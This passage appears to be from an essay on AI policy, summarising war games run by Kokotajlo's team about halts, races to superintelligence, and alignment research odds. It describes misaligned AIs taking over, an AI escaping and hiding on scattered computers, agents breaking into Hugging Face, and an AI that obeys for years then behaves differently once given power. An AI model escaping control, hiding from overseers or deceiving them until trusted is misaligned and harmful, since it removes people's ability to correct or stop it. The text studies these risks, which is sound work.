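Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games in which participants play governments, companies and AIs. In most of them, the players race to superintelligence. About ten games began with the US and China already wanting something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. The games show how plans might fail, but they are weak evidence of how likely each failure is, because the team that designed them also advocates Plan A.

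In roughly two of the games, an incomplete halt ended in disaster. In one, the players limited compute without making research transparent. Few people could work with the advanced AIs, and the AIs could not do alignment research themselves, so the players learned little about alignment in several years. A new American administration then lifted the limits, companies rushed to build superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

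In three or four other games, countries shut down most of their data centres, often after an AI had escaped. By the end, the escaped AI was hiding on scattered computers, and the US, China or both were running a small secret project. An international group with most of the world's compute was trying to agree on what to do next. The players ran out of time before finding out who would win.

Efforts to align AI can also fail for lack of coordination. In one game, AIs at several companies said they did not think they could align their successors and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster because they feared their rivals would not stop. In another game, the developers did align their AIs, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

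Partial success with alignment might even make people less careful. Users will closely watch an agent that often disobeys. But if an agent obeys for years, people may put it in charge of laboratories, factories and weapons, and then have no way to stop it if it behaves differently once it has that power.

A half measure such as a short halt can still help if researchers use the time well. If they have a 10% chance each year of finding a sufficient method of alignment, their chance of success is 2.6% in three months, 27% in three years and 65% in ten. The early years would count for more if, as Carlsmith expects, researchers started with the easier problems. These figures assume that researchers can study capable systems during the halt, which the players in the failed war game largely could not. The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, so a halt agreed now would leave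 researchers with agents at least as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.
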